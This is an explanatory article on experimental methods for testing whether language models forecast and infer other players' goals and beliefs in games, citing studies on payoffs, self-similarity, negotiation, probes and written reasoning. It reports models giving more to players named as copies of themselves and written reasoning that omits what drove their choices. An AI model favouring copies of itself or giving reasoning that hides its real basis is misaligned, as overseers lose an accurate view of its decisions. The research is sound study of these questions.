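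Showing the other player's payoffs in some runs and omitting them in others tests goal attribution. A model that only counts moves doesn't use the hider's payoffs, so its choice should stay the same. But omitting the payoffs also shortens the prompt and removes numbers that might themselves influence the choice. As with shuffled beliefs, it is better to keep the prompt's form and change its content, for example by giving the hider a bonus for choosing the tree in half of the runs and the wall in the rest.

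The names of the actions can hide the effect of payoffs. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger of four models almost always cooperated when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the payoffs changed. When the researchers renamed them "Circle" and "Square", all four models played a noisy mixture. An experimenter who used the familiar names might conclude that a model can't reason about payoffs when it was only reacting to a word.

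### People, other AI systems and copies

Some experiments change only who the other players are said to be. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to guess two-thirds of the average, 50 times under each of three descriptions. These are some of the median guesses:

| Model | Against people | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
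| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kim classified 21 of the models as "self-aware" because they guessed significantly lower against AI models than against people, and no higher against models like themselves. Their typical guess was 20 against people, and 0 against both AI models and models like themselves. Kim concludes that such models consistently rank themselves as most rational, other AI systems next and people last. But the classification partly guarantees this result, since it excludes models that don't fit the pattern, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

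Answers differ greatly depending on whether the prompt describes the other players as people or AI models, so the model can't simply be giving the same answer every time. This is some evidence of action forecasting, but a model could also have recalled the usual human guesses and the equilibrium, and matched each to a word in the prompt.

The evidence about "AI models like you" is much weaker. Twelve of the 21 models had already reached 0 against other AI models, so their median couldn't fall further. A lower guess also needn't mean that a model thinks it is more rational than other AI systems. It may only expect copies of itself to give the same answer, and 0 is the only guess that is a best response when every player makes it. Kim acknowledges the floor at 0 and the results' sensitivity to wording.

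*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a two-player public goods game with 20 rounds. Each player received 10 points per round, and each point put in the shared pot returned 0.8 points to each player. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. The prompt identified the other player either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the tested model's own name.

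When both players had instructions to maximise their own points, the name raised contributions by about 3 points per round for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When both had instructions to put collective welfare first, it lowered GPT-4o's contributions by 2.3 points and Sonnet's by 0.4. For every model except Llama 4, a gap of 2 to 3 points appeared in the first round, so learning during the game can't explain it.

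Expecting a copy to return the favour might explain why a selfish model would give more to it, but not why a model told to value collective welfare would give less. When Long and Teplica rephrased the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and no longer asked for reasoning, the two selfish models' increases shrank to 0.1 and 0.5 points. The name clearly affected the models, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so by changing what they expected the other player to do.

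*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a more precise version, in which nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading a score for their similarity to the other player. Six of them always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching somewhere between 60% and 80%.

This is roughly where a simple calculation would put the switch. Let s be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperating is better when:

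3s > s + 5(1 − s), or s > 5/7 ≈ 71%

A model that made this calculation would be forecasting, even though game theorists would object that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting still earns more whatever the other does. An experimenter could test whether a model made the calculation by raising the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 10 points, which would move the threshold to 83%. A model that had only learned to be kind to similar players would have no reason to switch at the new threshold. Some of the models also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, which suggests that merely mentioning similarity influenced them.

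### What a negotiator's offers reveal

In most negotiations, nobody announces their preferences, so a player has to infer them. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, gave eight models the offers that one side had made in 60 simulated negotiations. The models had to estimate how much that side cared about each issue and how much it liked each option. In this notation, Wᵢ is the importance of issue i and Vᵢ(o) is the value of what offer o gives on that issue:

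Value of offer o = W₁V₁(o) + W₂V₂(o) + …

A standard counting method assumes that people hold firm on what matters to them. Each time an issue stays the same from one offer to the next, it gains 1 − t points, where t is the share of the negotiation time that has passed. Suppose a buyer makes new offers at t = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the warranty never changes, it gains 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8 points. If the colour stays the same only at t = 0.2, it gains 0.8 points. The warranty's estimated weight is then 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.8), or 69%.

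The researchers measured the correlation between each estimated ranking of possible deals and the true one, where 1 means perfect agreement. In a negotiation about a car, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80 and the counting method 0.71. In the Island domain, where the sides' interests conflicted most, the counting method scored 0.90 and the best language model, Grok 3, scored 0.85. In two of the other three domains, the best language model tied with a refined counting method.

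These scores show that the models can estimate goals from behaviour, but the prompt included guidance on how to do it, namely that early offers reflect true ideals and that frequent changes mean an issue is less important. The simulated negotiators mostly followed such patterns. A negotiator who held firm on a trivial issue as a bluff would be a harder test.

The models also only had to report the preferences, not use them in bargaining. Cosentino and colleagues found that a model that knows the other side's priorities may simply give in to them. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a system that connects the two steps by having a language model imitate the opponent, based on earlier negotiations, to predict its behaviour. If such a system bargained better, that would show that the predictions are useful, but not that the language model would make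 them without this procedure.

### Naming the strategies from the sidelines

An observer makes no moves and has nothing to win, so its answers test only what it can infer. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had three models, all now old, watch 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and name both players' strategies from a list of 19. The table gives the share of rounds in which a model named both correctly.

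| Observer | Biased player against one that always makes the same move | Two biased players | One player reacts to the other's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.5% | 41.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.5% | 0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Picking two names at random would succeed about 0.3% of the time. Even o3 had almost no success with the reactive player. This may be because, according to its written explanations, it counted how often each player made each move and looked for the closest match on the list. Counting can identify a player who favours paper, but recognising a reactive player requires comparing each move with the opponent's previous one.

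### Evidence from inside the model

A model may infer something correctly and still report it wrongly. Sobotka and colleagues found that probes could often recover hidden facts from a model's internal activity more accurately than the model reported them. GPT-5.4's poor belief reports might therefore understate what it had inferred, but outside researchers can't check this because the model is closed.

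The internal information also had weaknesses. One experiment described two types of opponent in the prompt and used a probe to read which type the model believed it was facing. The probe's accuracy exceeded 75% for the larger models when the types differed only in how often they chose each action. It fell below 65% when each type also played differently in "blue" and "red" rounds. In the version closest to goal attribution, the types differed only in their payoffs, so the model first had to work out how each would play. Accuracy in that version was sometimes close to chance.

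The models also became worse at updating their internal beliefs. In repeated games with two actions, their updates at first roughly followed Bayes' rule, but by round 10 the correlation between their updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

To test whether the beliefs affected choices, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity in the direction the probe associated with a different opponent. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices towards those they made against that kind of opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss 20B playing poker, the result was close to chance. The models may make little use of their beliefs, or the direction that best predicts a belief may not be the one they use.

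Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices more, but didn't reliably earn them more points. The models also strongly favoured whichever option was listed first. They often gave the best response to the decoded belief a probability above 0.9 when it was listed first, but a much lower one when it was listed second.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) tracks a model's belief about its opponent while the model writes out its reasoning. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, the model ended with the wrong idea of its opponent, increasingly mistaking it for a player that always defects. When the model identified tit-for-tat correctly, it learned to cooperate.

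The model's own moves may have caused part of this error. Once both players are defecting, tit-for-tat and always-defect make the same moves, so the model can't tell them apart from the record. It could have distinguished them by cooperating once. So a player in a live game may draw reasonable conclusions from what it has seen and still fail to identify its opponent, because it never tries the move that would reveal the difference.

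### What written reasoning can add

Written reasoning can suggest where a model went wrong, as o3's counting did. It can also expose a contradiction, as when GPT-4o mini wrote that a player preferred paper but concluded that this matched the rock-biased strategy.

Agreement between a model's reasoning and its move is weaker evidence than it seems. In a pilot by Xie and colleagues, all 54 of GPT-5.4's choices in each of three prompt formats were the best response to the probability it had just written down. But a language model writes each part of its answer after reading the earlier parts, so it may fit its move to its stated belief even if it would have chosen the same move without one. A better test is to replace the stated belief and see whether the move changes.

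Reasoning can also leave out what mattered. Long and Teplica's models seldom wrote about playing against themselves, although the name changed their contributions.

Asking for an explanation can change the behaviour under test. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply before choosing, it scored 9 points more per match as hider against ToM2. Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as seeker against win-stay/lose-switch with the longer format, though the runs compared also differed in other ways. An experimenter who wants to know how a model normally plays therefore needs some runs where the model is asked only for a move.

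### Which tests need only actions

| Test | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| True against shuffled beliefs | Actions, scored against the best response |
| Same record, different described opponent | Actions |
| Other player's payoffs shown, hidden or swapped | Actions |
| Accuracy of forecasts and beliefs | Reported probabilities |
| Preferences inferred from offers | Reported preferences |
| Naming the strategies in play | Reported names |
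| Reading beliefs from internal activity | Access to the model's internal activity |
| Altering internal beliefs | Internal access and actions |

An experimenter can also run the payoff-change test in reverse, to estimate a forecast from actions alone. Let v be the seeker's payoff for finding the hider behind the wall, with the other payoffs as before, and let q be its forecast that the hider will choose the tree. The two places are equally good when:

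q = (v + 1)/(v + 3)

The experimenter can infer the model's forecast without asking for a probability by offering different values of v in fresh runs with the same record. If the model chooses the tree when v is 3 and the wall when v is 4, its forecast lies between 4/6 and 5/7 (about 0.67 and 0.71).

This calculation assumes that the model best-responds to its forecast. If the model forecasts well but confuses the seeker's role with the hider's, the result will be misleading. The experimenter can check this assumption by stating the true probability in some runs and seeing whether the model switches at the right value of v.
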